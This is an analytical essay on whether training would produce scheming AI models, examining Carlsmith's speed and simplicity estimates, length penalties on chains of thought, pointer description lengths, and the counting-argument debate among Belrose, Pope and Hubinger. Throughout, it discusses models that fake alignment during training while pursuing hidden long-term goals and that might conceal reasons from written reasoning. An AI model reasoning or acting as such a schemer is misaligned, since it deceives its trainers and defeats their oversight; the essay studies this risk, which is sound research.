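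Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation the extra reasoning uses. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, and the model can't begin its task until it has decided, then scheming uses about 0.1% of the available computation. He also supposes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. A 0.0001% saving in parameters would have to outweigh a 0.1% loss in computation, and he guesses that it would not.

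The two percentages differ by a factor of 1,000, but one is a share of steps and the other a share of parameters. Comparing them directly assumes that 1% of the steps matters about as much to training as 1% of the parameters, and he gives no evidence for this. Part of his reasoning avoids the problem by appealing to reward, since a model that spends steps on scheming has fewer left for its task. A fixed depth could therefore disadvantage schemers even though finishing early earns no reward. But schemers lose reward only if those steps would have improved the answer, and in a network with more layers than the task needs, the loss could be zero.

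Carlsmith acknowledges that the calculation is hazy. It may not apply to a model that can decide to play along while other parts of the network work on the task, or to one that remembers its decision. His best guess is that the speed disadvantage of scheming outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. But he thinks both effects could easily be "in the noise" compared with factors such as when developers stop training. A training process has to optimise quite hard before a difference of 0.1% affects which model it produces, and he doesn't assume that training will optimise that hard.

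### Penalties on written reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, developers can penalise it for taking more steps. The written reasoning is called a chain of thought, and each token in it (a word or part of a word) requires another pass through the network. Hubinger suggested in 2022 that chains of thought might create a bias towards using less computation on average. Long chains are expensive to produce, so developers now have a commercial reason to penalise length when they train models by reinforcement learning.

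In *Side effects of length penalty in RL* (2026), Luc Feron and a co-author applied such a penalty to small open models as they learned to solve maths problems. A wrong answer earned 0, and a correct one earned

1 − α × S(z),

where α sets the strength of the penalty, z is how many standard deviations longer the answer is than the average correct answer to the same problem, and S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. With α at 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.8. One that is a standard deviation longer earns about 0.71, and one that is a standard deviation shorter about 0.89. However long it is, a correct answer always earns at least 0.6.

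Penalizing length relative to the average discourages extra steps, but a schemer might avoid the penalty. If every correct answer contained 50 tokens of scheming, the average length would also rise by 50, and no answer would lose any reward. Training could remove the scheming only if the model sometimes left it out and still got the answer right.

These experiments also bear on whether selecting for speed makes models uncompetitive. Feron and the co-author found that the penalised model kept its accuracy on a maths competition held after its training data ended. *Shorten After You're Right* (2026) penalises length only when the answer is correct, accuracy is improving steadily, and the answer exceeds the shortest correct one by more than a set margin. Responses on logic problems became 40% shorter while performance rose by 14 points, and responses on maths problems became 33% shorter with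 no loss of performance. So developers can reduce average step count considerably without the damage that Hubinger predicted from double descent. However, a schemer's extra tokens also escape the penalty if they fit within the margin.

The savings have a limit. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) compared several ways of controlling length. They warned in an early version that penalties may hinder learning to reason, and reported in a later one that accuracy in both maths and programming is highest at an intermediate length. The accuracy of a model's most common answer kept improving with length, even in settings where the accuracy of individual answers had levelled off or begun to fall. A mild penalty may therefore do no harm, but one harsh enough to remove every unnecessary step would probably remove useful ones too.

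Models trained under a length penalty also take shortcuts unrelated to scheming. Feron and a co-author asked a model to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained exactly one. Before training, the model checked word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the penalty, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had gone through the text a paragraph at a time. With 100 trials each, this is suggestive but not conclusive. The shorter strategy happened to be less careful, and a penalty on tokens applies to careful checking as much as to plotting.

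*Side effects of length penalty in RL* tests whether a model under pressure to be brief leaves its real reasons out of its written reasoning. It adds a hint, such as a professor's opinion, to multiple-choice questions and looks at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Models trained with stronger length penalties were more likely to give the hint as a reason. At the strongest penalty, about 59% of the increase was not explained by shorter answers alone. An earlier paper had found the opposite, but it searched for keywords, so it also counted answers that mentioned the professor and then claimed to ignore the opinion. The new result is mildly reassuring about written reasoning, although relying on a hint is very different from having a secret long-term goal.

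Length penalties also apply only to tokens, so a schemer that decides to play along within a single pass, without writing its plan down, incurs no penalty for that decision. In Carlsmith's imagined network, the ten steps of that decision would take up about a thousandth of a pass. A token penalty could put pressure on a schemer whose reasoning is too long to fit in the layers, as checking for traps might be, but it would not affect the quickest schemers.

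## Carlsmith on the cost of pointing a goal at a learned concept

In section 4.3 of his report, Carlsmith estimates how much simpler a schemer's goal could be than the goal of a model that shares its trainers' goals. His estimate of the saving starts at a million parameters and ends at about fifty. When he weighs the saving against the schemer's extra reasoning, he puts it at no more than a millionth of the network's parameters. But under the kind of simplicity prior that Hubinger's argument assumes, a saving of fifty bits would almost settle the question in the schemer's favour. The importance of the saving therefore depends heavily on how training turns it into a probability.

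### Two kinds of simplicity

Carlsmith complains that writers on this subject are often vague about what they mean by simplicity and how training would select for it. He sets trivial simplicity aside and distinguishes re-writing simplicity, which is measured by the amount of code needed to write out the network's algorithm, from parameter simplicity, which is measured by the number of parameters the network uses to encode it.

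An algorithm that is short when written as code can take many parameters in a neural network. The search for prime factors needs up to 1,022 divisions. In Python, a loop of under 100 characters can do them all, but a network that passes each input through its layers once may need a separate division circuit for every number it tries. At 500 parameters per circuit, that would take 511,000 parameters.

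Carlsmith mostly works with parameter simplicity, although he leaves open exactly how to measure it. Parameter simplicity doesn't require an arbitrary choice of programming language, and parameters are a resource that training certainly has to work with. He also avoids assuming what he calls "simplicity realism", the view that all the different measures track one objective simplicity.

Carlsmith's main reason for thinking that training favours parameter simplicity is that the parameters it frees can be used to increase reward elsewhere. He calls this the "contributors to reward" frame. If short programs also tend to use few parameters, training will favour those too. In his alternative "extra criteria" frame, training favours simple models for their simplicity as well as their reward. He thinks the experiments with randomly drawn weights may support this second frame, but says he hasn't looked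 into them in depth.

Carlsmith points out in a note that one common explanation for an extra preference for simplicity doesn't apply to goals. The explanation is that patterns in the world tend to be simple, so a learner that expects simple patterns predicts well. A model's beliefs about coins can be true or false, but unless some form of moral realism holds, there is no true goal for it to discover. The preference might still carry over from beliefs to goals, much as a person who doesn't believe in moral facts might still like a tidy morality, but the success of simple theories in prediction is no evidence that it does.

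### From a million parameters to fifty

Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept like honesty. Models such as GPT-4 have roughly a trillion parameters. He supposes that at most 1% of them, or ten billion, represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model has at least 10,000 such concepts. That gives each concept at most a million parameters. If a schemer's goal took a single parameter, leaving honesty out of its goal would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the network.

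Carlsmith calls a million parameters the maximum for honesty, but his calculation gives only the average per concept. If the other 9,999 concepts took half a million parameters each, honesty could still take about five billion. He has some room for error, since he could have assumed far more than 10,000 concepts. A large dictionary has about 500,000 words, and that many concepts would bring the average down to 20,000 parameters.

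The second estimate makes most of this irrelevant. Nobody expects a schemer to do without the concept of honesty, because it has to understand what its trainers want in order to fake it. Every candidate model therefore contains the concept, and the only difference is in what it takes to turn the concept into a goal. Carlsmith suspects that training can reuse most of the parameters that already represent it. He compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* is probably harder to learn, but once you understand both, it isn't obvious that wanting *wabi-sabi* takes up more of your brain. (He means aiming at it, which may be much easier than achieving it.)

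If a goal uses one of Hubinger's pointers, so that it amounts to "go for that", with "that" picking out something in the world model, it is unclear why a complex concept should need a longer pointer than a simple one. Carlsmith considers one way it might, in which the network keeps its concepts in a numbered store, smallest first. In his example, pleasure takes 23 parameters and is number 15, while *wabi-sabi* takes 10,000 parameters and is number 125,355. In binary, 15 has four digits and 125,355 has seventeen, so even in a store that makes complex concepts harder to reach, a concept more than 400 times as large needs a pointer only 13 bits longer. There is also no evident reason for a network to order its concepts by size. It might instead give the shortest numbers to the concepts it uses most.

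Carlsmith thinks the best version of the simplicity argument ignores the size of concepts and compares only their positions. Suppose the trainers' goal is number 12,634. An intended-goal model has to point there, but a schemer can use any concept that makes a suitable long-term goal, and some of those may be among the first hundred. This does give schemers an advantage, but its size depends on how the network writes its numbers:

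| Way of writing the number | Bits for concept 100 | Bits for concept 12,634 | Difference | Odds if each bit halves the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every number padded to 50 digits | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Plain binary | 7 | 14 | 7 | 128 to 1 |
| Binary with zeros in front to mark the length | 13 | 27 | 14 | 16,384 to 1 |

The last row uses a code from Ebtekar and colleagues, who need numbers that a machine can read without being told where they end. As far as anyone knows, none of the three codes is the right one for a neural network. The store is a metaphor, and Carlsmith warns against relying on it.

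His final estimate is an upper limit that doesn't depend on the choice of code. Suppose the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵. Each could have its own 50-bit string, so an efficient system of pointers needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the simplest suitable goal for a non-schemer has a pointer of about average length, a schemer can save at most 50 bits. He allows one parameter per bit, so the saving is at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

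Assuming one parameter per bit favours the simplicity argument, because a network can store more than one bit in each parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on random strings, which can only be memorised. The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter across two such studies. At those rates, 50 bits would fit into 13 to 25 parameters, provided the network stores its pointers as efficiently as it stores random strings.

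The figure of 2⁵⁰ concepts is harder to accept. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters hold 3.6 trillion bits, or about three thousandths of a bit for each concept. Nearly all of the concepts would have to be combinations that the network can build from a much smaller stock, as people make sentences from words. Carlsmith says that the precise number doesn't matter much, which is true if we are counting parameters. With 500,000 concepts, the longest pointer would need 19 bits, and both 19 and 50 bits are negligible in a network with a trillion parameters. But if each bit halves a goal's probability, a goal that needs 50 bits is about two billion times less likely than one that needs 19.

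### How little it takes to redirect a network

A more recent experiment provides some evidence that redirecting what a network has already learned can take very few parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a language model with 7.6 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 numbers. Each number scales a fixed random pattern of changes to the existing weights, so the 13 numbers can recombine what is already there but can store almost nothing new. The model's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 76% to 91%, and with 120 numbers it reached 95%.

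Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each come to 208 bits, so anyone who has the original model and the recipe for the fixed patterns could rebuild the improved model from a message of that length. Larger models also needed smaller updates to get most of the possible improvement. This fits Carlsmith's guess that a network with a rich world model needs little more to put that world model to a new use.

The training method also mattered, since accuracy reached only 83% when the researchers trained the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions. They suggest that a model trained by imitation has to absorb every detail of the examples, whereas a model trained with rewards learns only which answers were good.

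However, the experiment changed how well a model solves problems, and there is no sign that it changed the model's goals. The researchers also note that this family of models may have seen similar problems before. They imposed the limit of 13 numbers themselves, whereas ordinary training can change every weight, and the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would make the smallest change that works. To assess the argument about schemers, we would need to know whether pointing a model at honesty takes more bits than pointing it at paperclips, and we can't learn that from an experiment with one target.

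### A tiny share or enormous odds

Under a prior that halves a model's probability with each extra bit, a model that needs 50 more bits is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times less likely. The same estimate seems negligible when expressed as 50 parameters out of a trillion, but a simplicity prior does not divide the difference by the size of the network. A gap of 50 bits gives the same odds in a network of a thousand parameters as in one of a trillion.

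The argument for schemers depends on treating a difference in bits as a difference in odds. A gap of 50 bits is much closer to Hubinger's example of a small gap (10 bits) than to his large one (10,000), but to overcome it a developer would have to train about 10¹⁵ models and discard the schemers, which no developer could do. If training favors simpler goals only because they free up parameters, the argument fails, because it is hard to see how 50 more parameters would help a trillion-parameter network.

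Carlsmith needs the share of parameters when he calls the advantage very small. He is on firmer ground to the extent that training certainly does select for reward. He also suggests that savings might matter more early in training, when the network is weaker and has less to spare. (At that stage, however, it may not yet have learned the concept that a pointer is supposed to pick out.)

Carlsmith's case for looking at reward first works better when rewards differ. He compares training to a house buyer who searches hard for the lowest price but also has other tastes that nobody understands well. To predict which house the buyer chooses, he would look at the prices. But the simplicity argument starts with goals that get equal reward, like two houses at the same price, so we can only go on the buyer's other tastes. His speed argument offers an answer, since it implies that a schemer's extra reasoning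 makes the rewards unequal. He also concedes that the simplicity argument could survive if training favored simplicity for its own sake, and strongly enough, but he asks why anyone should think it does.

One theoretical result makes the idea less far-fetched than it sounds. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend singular learning theory to models that learn from reward. They study an idealised learner that spreads its belief over all weight settings and shifts it towards those that do well. For a region of weight space around one solution, they define a free energy, which is roughly

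n × regret + λ log n.

Here n is the number of episodes, regret is how far the solution's average reward falls short of the best possible, and λ is the local learning coefficient, which reflects how many effective parameters the solution uses. The probability the learner assigns to a region falls exponentially as the region's free energy rises.

Suppose two solutions have the same regret, but one has a λ that is lower by 2.5. After a million episodes, the formula gives odds of 10¹⁵ to 1 (a million to the power of 2.5) in favour of the solution with the lower λ. In a well-behaved model, each weight adds one half to λ, so a difference of 2.5 is five weights. For this learner, saving five weights can produce the same odds as 50 bits, however large the network is.

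The same formula shows how fragile those odds are. Suppose the best policy earns 1 per episode, and the simpler solution earns 0.0035% less than its rival. Over a million episodes that adds 35 to its free energy, which is about what it gained from its lower λ, and the two come out roughly level. If it earned 0.1% less, the odds would be more than 10⁴⁰⁰ to 1 against it. Carlsmith guessed that scheming takes up about 0.1% of a model's computation. That needn't cost 0.1% of its reward, but a loss even a twentieth as large would be enough to reverse the odds in this example. (The exact figures depend on how the theory scales reward, which is a matter of choice.)

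Elliott and colleagues tested the trade-off on a simulated mouse that has to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner. In a typical run, the mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and collected the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight for the cheese. The average estimate of λ rose from about 28 to 126 and then 329 over these stages, while regret fell. So training began with a simple policy and moved to more complex ones that earned more, as the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't test whether training favors the simpler of two policies that earn the same, which is the case that matters most for schemers.

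The result also doesn't justify halving a goal's probability for each bit in its pointer. It concerns volume, and Bushnaq could not prove the conjecture that links short programs to large volumes. Elliott and colleagues say the relation between their learner and gradient descent is still an open problem. So nobody has shown that a 50-bit pointer makes a goal 10¹⁵ times less likely. But Carlsmith hasn't shown that the effect is negligible either, because dividing by a trillion makes sense only if simplicity matters solely through reward.

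### Hydrogen

If training did favour short goals this strongly, it would also affect which schemer we should expect. Carlsmith uses maximising hydrogen as a stand-in for the simplest long-term goal a schemer could have. If the training path made no difference and the pointer to hydrogen were seven bits shorter than the pointer to gold, a hydrogen-maximiser would be 128 times as likely as a gold-maximiser, even if training had been about gold coins throughout.

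Most stories about schemers instead predict a goal left over from training, such as getting gold or following curiosity for ever. Carlsmith admits that part of his scepticism about the hydrogen prediction comes from doubting that we can ignore the training path. He notes that human goals have a recognisable connection to reproductive fitness, which fits the hydrogen prediction poorly. But evolution's outcome probably depends a great deal on its path, so the comparison tells us little about a process whose outcome doesn't depend on the path taken.

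A defender of the simplicity argument could reply that training makes the relevant concepts easier to point at. Humans find "threat" a simpler concept than "hydrogen", presumably because threats mattered more to our ancestors. This would explain why a schemer might want gold. But it would also shorten the pointers to reward and to the trainers' goal, which are among the concepts most relevant to training. Schemers might still have a simplicity advantage if some other prominent concept had an even shorter pointer, but far fewer goals could now give them that advantage.

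The prediction of hydrogen is a problem only for those who rely on the odds. Someone who thinks simplicity matters only because it frees parameters has no reason to expect hydrogen, since saving seven bits would not noticeably affect reward.

### What the world model makes shorter

Ebtekar and colleagues describe reuse more exactly with the term "generalized pointer", which means any string that lets a reader recover a piece of information. One can point to *Hamlet* with the full text, a compressed file, a command that downloads it, or the words "Text of Hamlet" if the reader knows the play by heart. Which of these works depends on what the reader already has, which they call the reader's "information vantage point". After training, a network's weights can be part of its vantage point.

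Applying this to goals gives conditional description length. Let K(g) be the length of the shortest program that specifies a goal g from scratch, and K(g | w) the length of the shortest one that can consult the world model w. Honesty might take a million parameters to specify from scratch, or 3.6 million bits at 3.6 bits each, but only 50 bits given the world model. In this sense, reusing a concept clearly takes few extra bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues use the same quantity for texts, and count a text as memorised if it becomes shorter to describe once the model is available. They can estimate this from the probability the model gives the text, but nobody has a comparable way to measure K(g | w).

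As with the two reporters in "Eliciting latent knowledge", though, the network's existing knowledge makes both a schemer's goal and a non-schemer's goal shorter to specify. Reusing a concept takes fewer bits than storing a second copy, so a model will probably point at a concept it has already learned, but we can't infer from this which one. The argument about schemers therefore depends on the few bits of difference that remain after the million-bit savings cancel.

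A richer world model doesn't automatically make the pointer to a goal shorter either. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that holds every possible 410-page book. Directions to a particular book there would be as long as the book, unless it had a special place, such as *Hamlet* on an altar. Similarly, a network that can represent every conceivable goal has a short pointer to a particular goal only if it makes that goal easier to reach than others. We would have to study trained networks to learn whether they do this for honesty, because it doesn't follow from the definition.

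Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no predictor can do much better than their ideal learner unless it contains extra information about the data. This is a good reason to prefer short pointers for prediction. But a schemer and an intended-goal model that behave identically in training predict the training data equally well, so the theorem gives no reason to favor either goal.

### Reuse can take more steps

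A short pointer may take a long time to follow. Ebtekar and colleagues set no limit on computation time, so they count a command as short even if it starts a huge search. But a network has a limited number of layers in which to run that search.

A model can learn two facts and still fail to combine them. Suppose it has learned that Russ's spouse is Hay, and separately that Hay was born in a town called Showing. To say where Russ's spouse was born, it must first identify Hay and then retrieve the town. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that language models often fail to combine separately learned facts unless they write out the intermediate step. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) traces the sequence inside the network. The lower layers identify the spouse and the lookup of the birthplace happens in the upper layers, but by then the signal may have passed the layers that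 store the birthplace. Feeding the representation of the spouse from a later layer back into an earlier one often led the model to the right answer.

A goal that points at a concept could face the same problem. Suppose a network with 80 layers finishes computing its concept of what its trainers want by layer 60, but does most of its planning between layers 30 and 70. The finished concept would not be available for most of the planning. The network could store a second copy of the concept in an earlier layer, which would take many more bits but fewer sequential steps. If the number of steps matters most, the second copy may be the better option.

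There may also be a mismatch of format. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* suggests that a model learns to represent Hay one way when Hay is the answer, and that this representation may not work as the starting point for another lookup. *DiscoLoop* (2026) studied networks that run the same layers repeatedly, so that stored facts are available again on the second pass. These networks did better but still made mistakes. After the first pass, researchers could often read the intermediate answer off the network's activations almost perfectly, but its representation poorly matched the form in which the network normally takes in that word. The paper's new design, which passes on both forms, reached near-perfect accuracy on these tasks. So a concept can be plainly present in a network and still need conversion before another part can use it, and "go for that" leaves out the conversion.

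These experiments concern facts, and nobody has repeated them with goals. If the same limits apply, they would slow down any model that relies on pointers. A schemer would have no advantage, because it also has to consult its concept of what the trainers want, and must first work out why it should care.

### Reuse and volume

In terms of volume, "reuse is cheapest" would have to mean that many weight settings connect the network's planning to a concept it already has. This is plausible when the alternative is a second copy of the concept. If a copy needs a million weights and each has to lie in the right half of its range, the share of settings that contain the copy in a given place is 2^(−1,000,000). For a pointer that constrains 50 weights in the same way, the share is 2^(−50).

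Volume and description length can rank two pointers differently, because volume includes every way of making a connection, while description length depends only on the shortest. Suppose the planner can read honesty from 1,024 places in the network, and each connection constrains 50 weights. If the connections don't overlap, their shares add up to 2⁻⁴⁰. Suppose it can read hydrogen from only one place, with a connection that constrains 45 weights. Hydrogen then has the shorter pointer by five bits, but honesty has 32 times the volume.

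Concepts that matter throughout training may well leave traces in more parts of the network than concepts that rarely come up. If so, volume would favour goals with some connection to training over a goal about hydrogen, and might favour the trainers' goal most of all. But a schemer also uses its concept of the trainers' goal on every task, so the weights connecting that concept to its planning could be much the same as in a network that pursues the goal for its own sake. To compare the volumes, we would need to know how many weight settings make the network pursue the trainers' goal for its own sake and how many make it pursue that goal as a means to something else.

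## The counting argument, the overfitting parody and what is being counted

Nobody has counted the weight settings that would make a network a schemer, or the ones that would make it want what its trainers want. People who use the counting argument instead reason from the variety of goals that could lead a model to scheme, as Hubinger did in his first pass at measuring simplicity. Carlsmith thinks some version of this reasoning underlies most of the other arguments for expecting schemers.

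### Carlsmith's two versions

Carlsmith's strict version compares models that would all earn high reward. If the reward is for gold coins, an intended-goal model has to want gold coins. Other models that aren't schemers need goals that are nearly as specific, such as wanting the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, as long as doing well in training is a good way to gain power to pursue that goal. The high-reward models therefore include "more" schemers than non-schemers so, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

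Carlsmith does not rely on this version, because he can't see how to justify the last step. That step would follow if training were equally likely to select each individual model. But schemers differ from other models in ways that may lead training to favour or disfavour them as a group.

Carlsmith compares the problem to guessing where someone called Bob went for dinner in an area with ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai. The chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 83% if every restaurant is equally likely, and 33% if every cuisine is. When nobody knows which food Bob prefers, Carlsmith is tempted to move towards the lower figure. He thinks the number of restaurants still matters a little, since ten restaurants will vary more in quality than one. He also points out that people build working cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is one.

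Carlsmith is moved by a different argument, which he calls "hazy". There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility that training selects a schemer deserves substantial weight unless there is a further reason to think it won't. The number of goals still matters in this argument. A model might in principle do well in training because it wants its developers to get pay rises, but Carlsmith would take that possibility much less seriously because so few goals lead to it.

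He describes the hazy argument as unprincipled and informal, and would like someone to break it into parts that can be analysed separately. In a note, he worries that it may persuade him mainly because the people around him take scheming seriously. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human level and understands that it is in training. He says this is a gut estimate, and it reflects much more than counting.

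### Networks that should always overfit

A network overfits when it does well on its training data and badly on new data. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that if the strict counting argument were sound, networks would always overfit. By that argument's reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, because they can do almost anything on new data, while doing well on it requires computing a fairly specific function. Training should therefore select a network that overfits. People did once expect networks to overfit. A popular textbook from 2006 illustrates the danger with polynomials, since infinitely many pass through any set of data points and almost all of them are useless elsewhere.

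Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers in an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022). There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, pairs of numbers to add, and 19,999 possible sums. A function can assign any of the sums to any of the pairs, which gives 19,999^100,000,000 functions, or about 10^430,100,828. About 10^430,096,561 of these functions give the correct answers to all 992 problems in the training data.

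Only one of those functions always adds correctly, and a typical one gets about one new problem in 20,000 right. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what share of them would get more than half of the new problems right, but the number was too small for standard high-precision software. A rough bound puts it below one in 10 to the power of 184 million. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would have no realistic chance of learning to add. But networks do generalise on this task. Wider networks also usually generalise better than narrow ones, whereas random selection would make them generalise worse, because they can compute more functions and most of those are bad.

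The calculation counts functions, which here are complete lists of 100 million answers. Addition is one list, and so is each arbitrary jumble of sums. The calculation doesn't depend on how many weight settings produce each list, or on whether the network can produce it. Belrose and Pope note that writing down one list would take roughly 179 megabytes. A network with fewer than about 45 million weights, at 32 bits each, has fewer possible settings than there are lists, so it cannot produce most of the functions counted, and they have no volume in its weight space.

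Belrose and Pope checked whether networks are unable to represent bad solutions, meaning ones that fit the training data but fail on new data. They cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. The bad networks were often close to the good ones in weight space. So bad solutions exist and ordinary training avoids them, but we can't infer how much of the space they fill from finding some nearby.

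### Indifference and Bertrand's paradox

Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the principle of indifference, which says to give every possible outcome equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The principle works for which face a die lands on, but they point out that people design dice to behave that way. It fails for the angle at which a die comes to rest, since dice almost never end up balanced on a corner. Its answer also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the only outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a 50% chance.

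A May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong applies a classic example of this problem, Bertrand's paradox, to arguments about AI. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the edge. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. Each method treats something different as uniformly random, and the problem doesn't specify which method to use.

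Counting goals, programs or weight settings raises the same difficulty. In the toy network with two weights, the copying function was one of two functions but had only one of the four parameterizations. According to the post, counting arguments can be worth something, but they distort proportions much as a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

One commenter replied that the choice of method hardly matters here, because friendly goals would take up very little of almost any space of minds that wasn't designed to favour them. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The commenter then proposed counting every weight setting of an enormous language model at a fixed precision, and said that surely only a tiny fraction of the settings that produce a superintelligence would produce a friendly one. The author found this a more reasonable place to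 start but was not convinced. The author replied that very few of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. By the end, both accepted that a counting argument is some evidence. The author thinks it is weaker evidence the further the count is from how developers actually train a system.

For neural networks, Bertrand's paradox has a partial answer. Developers choose the distribution from which they draw a network's starting weights, so "a random network" has a definite meaning. Belrose made this point in the comments on the essay, and added that an argument based on this distribution would no longer be a counting argument, because it would not assume that anything is equally likely. Whatever we call it, we would need to know the volume of each type of model under the starting distribution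 and how closely gradient descent follows volume, and we can't learn either from a list of goals.

Belrose and Pope also consider a defence of counting goals based on the philosopher Michael Huemer's suggestion that indifference should apply only to whatever is more fundamental in an explanation. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, we could apply indifference to goals but not to behaviours. This would save the counting argument for schemers without saving the one for overfitting. Belrose and Pope reply that a goal is only a convenient summary of a system's behaviour, so there is nothing more fundamental to count. Belrose later explained that this reply is a fallback, needed only for readers who still accept some form of indifference.

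They illustrate it with a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system could search vastly more plans, they expect it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. This is a good example of a system that contains a score but does not scheme to maximise it. However, the system has no model of its own situation and does not plan ahead, and Carlsmith's argument is explicitly about models that do both. He also thinks real goals will probably be messy and hard to separate from the rest of a network, so counting one model for each goal is doubtful even if goals are real.

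### Functions, programs and parameterizations

Hubinger replied to the essay with an exercise. Some data points lie on a line, and a learner starts with a simplicity prior over programs. Someone argues that the learner will memorise the points, because there is only one way to implement a line but there are countless ways to memorise the points and do something different everywhere else. Hubinger says the mistake is in "only one way". By the argument from unused bits, a great many programs compute the same line, and he argues that they outnumber the programs that memorise the points.

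The addition example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a program is bad if it gets at least half of the 100 million problems wrong. If the 992 training problems were a random sample, a bad program had at most one chance in 2⁹⁹² of getting them all right. So on average, at most a fraction 2⁻⁹⁹² of all long strings are bad programs that fit the training data. The Python line `print(a+b)` has ten characters, or 80 bits. In a similar language that ignores whatever follows a complete program, a fraction 2⁻⁸⁰ of all long strings start with that line and add correctly. They outnumber the bad strings that fit by about 2⁹¹² to one.

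With functions, the training data remove bad candidates just as effectively, but addition starts as one function among 10 to the power of 430,100,828. A factor of 2⁹⁹², or about 10²⁹⁹, makes almost no difference to a number that large. The parody therefore refutes the step from "more functions" to "more likely". If we count programs with their unused bits instead, the same kind of reasoning correctly predicts that a learner will generalise.

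Hubinger agreed that a counting argument over functions does not work, and said that the counting arguments he likes "are and always have been about parameterizations rather than functions". Alex Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) grew out of a draft by Belrose and Pope, and one of its readers also objected that people such as Hubinger had never endorsed counting functions.

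Hubinger's talk, which counts essentially one internally aligned model, is hard to reconcile with this. A critic in the comments pointed out that "only one" makes no sense for parameterizations. For example, reordering the 512 neurons of a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. That alone gives each function more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ parameterizations in the typical case. Hubinger answered that he had been explaining the argument at a very high level.

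The reorderings don't help either side, because they multiply schemers just as much as intended-goal models. The relevant quantity is the ratio of the two volumes, which "one against a huge number" does not estimate. Turner thinks a repaired argument would have to start with how much parameter space leads to scheming, a question he considers much harder than counting functions. He reports that Hubinger agrees nobody understands parameter space well enough to make these arguments effectively.

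When the critic asked how he could then be counting parameterizations, Hubinger said that he uses the most realistic prior he can reason about, such as a speed prior or a circuit prior (which favours small circuits). This changes the measure again, because neither prior counts weight settings. In his 2022 talk, Hubinger also thought that speed favours the aligned models. He once hoped that a circuit prior might rule out deception and no longer thinks so, but that judgement is about circuits, and extending it to weights would need a separate argument.

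Belrose objected to the whole approach, arguing that theorems about priors over programs do not apply to deep learning. On this view, deep learning adjusts the numbers in a single calculation whose structure, size and running time are fixed, and does not search over programs or circuits of various lengths. Hubinger replied that restricting the mathematics to algorithms of a fixed size is trivially easy, and Belrose asked for an example.

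Bushnaq's later derivation fixes both the length of the programs and the number of steps, and functions with short programs still have the advantage. The obstacle is therefore the padding problem that blocked his attempts at a proof for networks, not fixed size and running time. Until someone shows that spare weights can vary nearly as freely as spare bits, Hubinger's exercise explains why a learner over programs would find the line, but only suggests why a network does.

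### The critics' own measures

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* also parodies the simplicity argument for scheming. In the parody, an overfitting network can do something very simple outside its training set, such as giving the same output every time, while a network that generalises has to behave in complicated ways on new inputs. Overfitting is therefore simpler, so training should prefer it. Belrose and Pope find this about as plausible, on its face, as the original argument.

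The overfitting parody is much less plausible if "simple" means having a short description, because it leaves out the part of the network that handles the training data. A network that answers 0 to every new addition problem still has to answer the 992 old ones correctly. Storing those problems and their sums takes about 40,000 bits. The network could calculate the sums instead, but it would then need to recognise the training problems, and listing them takes about 26,000 bits. Cleverer tricks may take fewer bits, but a bad program that fits the data almost certainly needs at least 900, compared with 80 for addition. This is because there are fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 900 bits, and each bad one has at most one chance in 2⁹⁹² of fitting the data.

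One commenter similarly complained that the essay confuses how simple a function is in the abstract with how many of the network's parameters it constrains. A constant output looks simple, but producing it everywhere except on 992 memorised problems constrains a lot of parameters.

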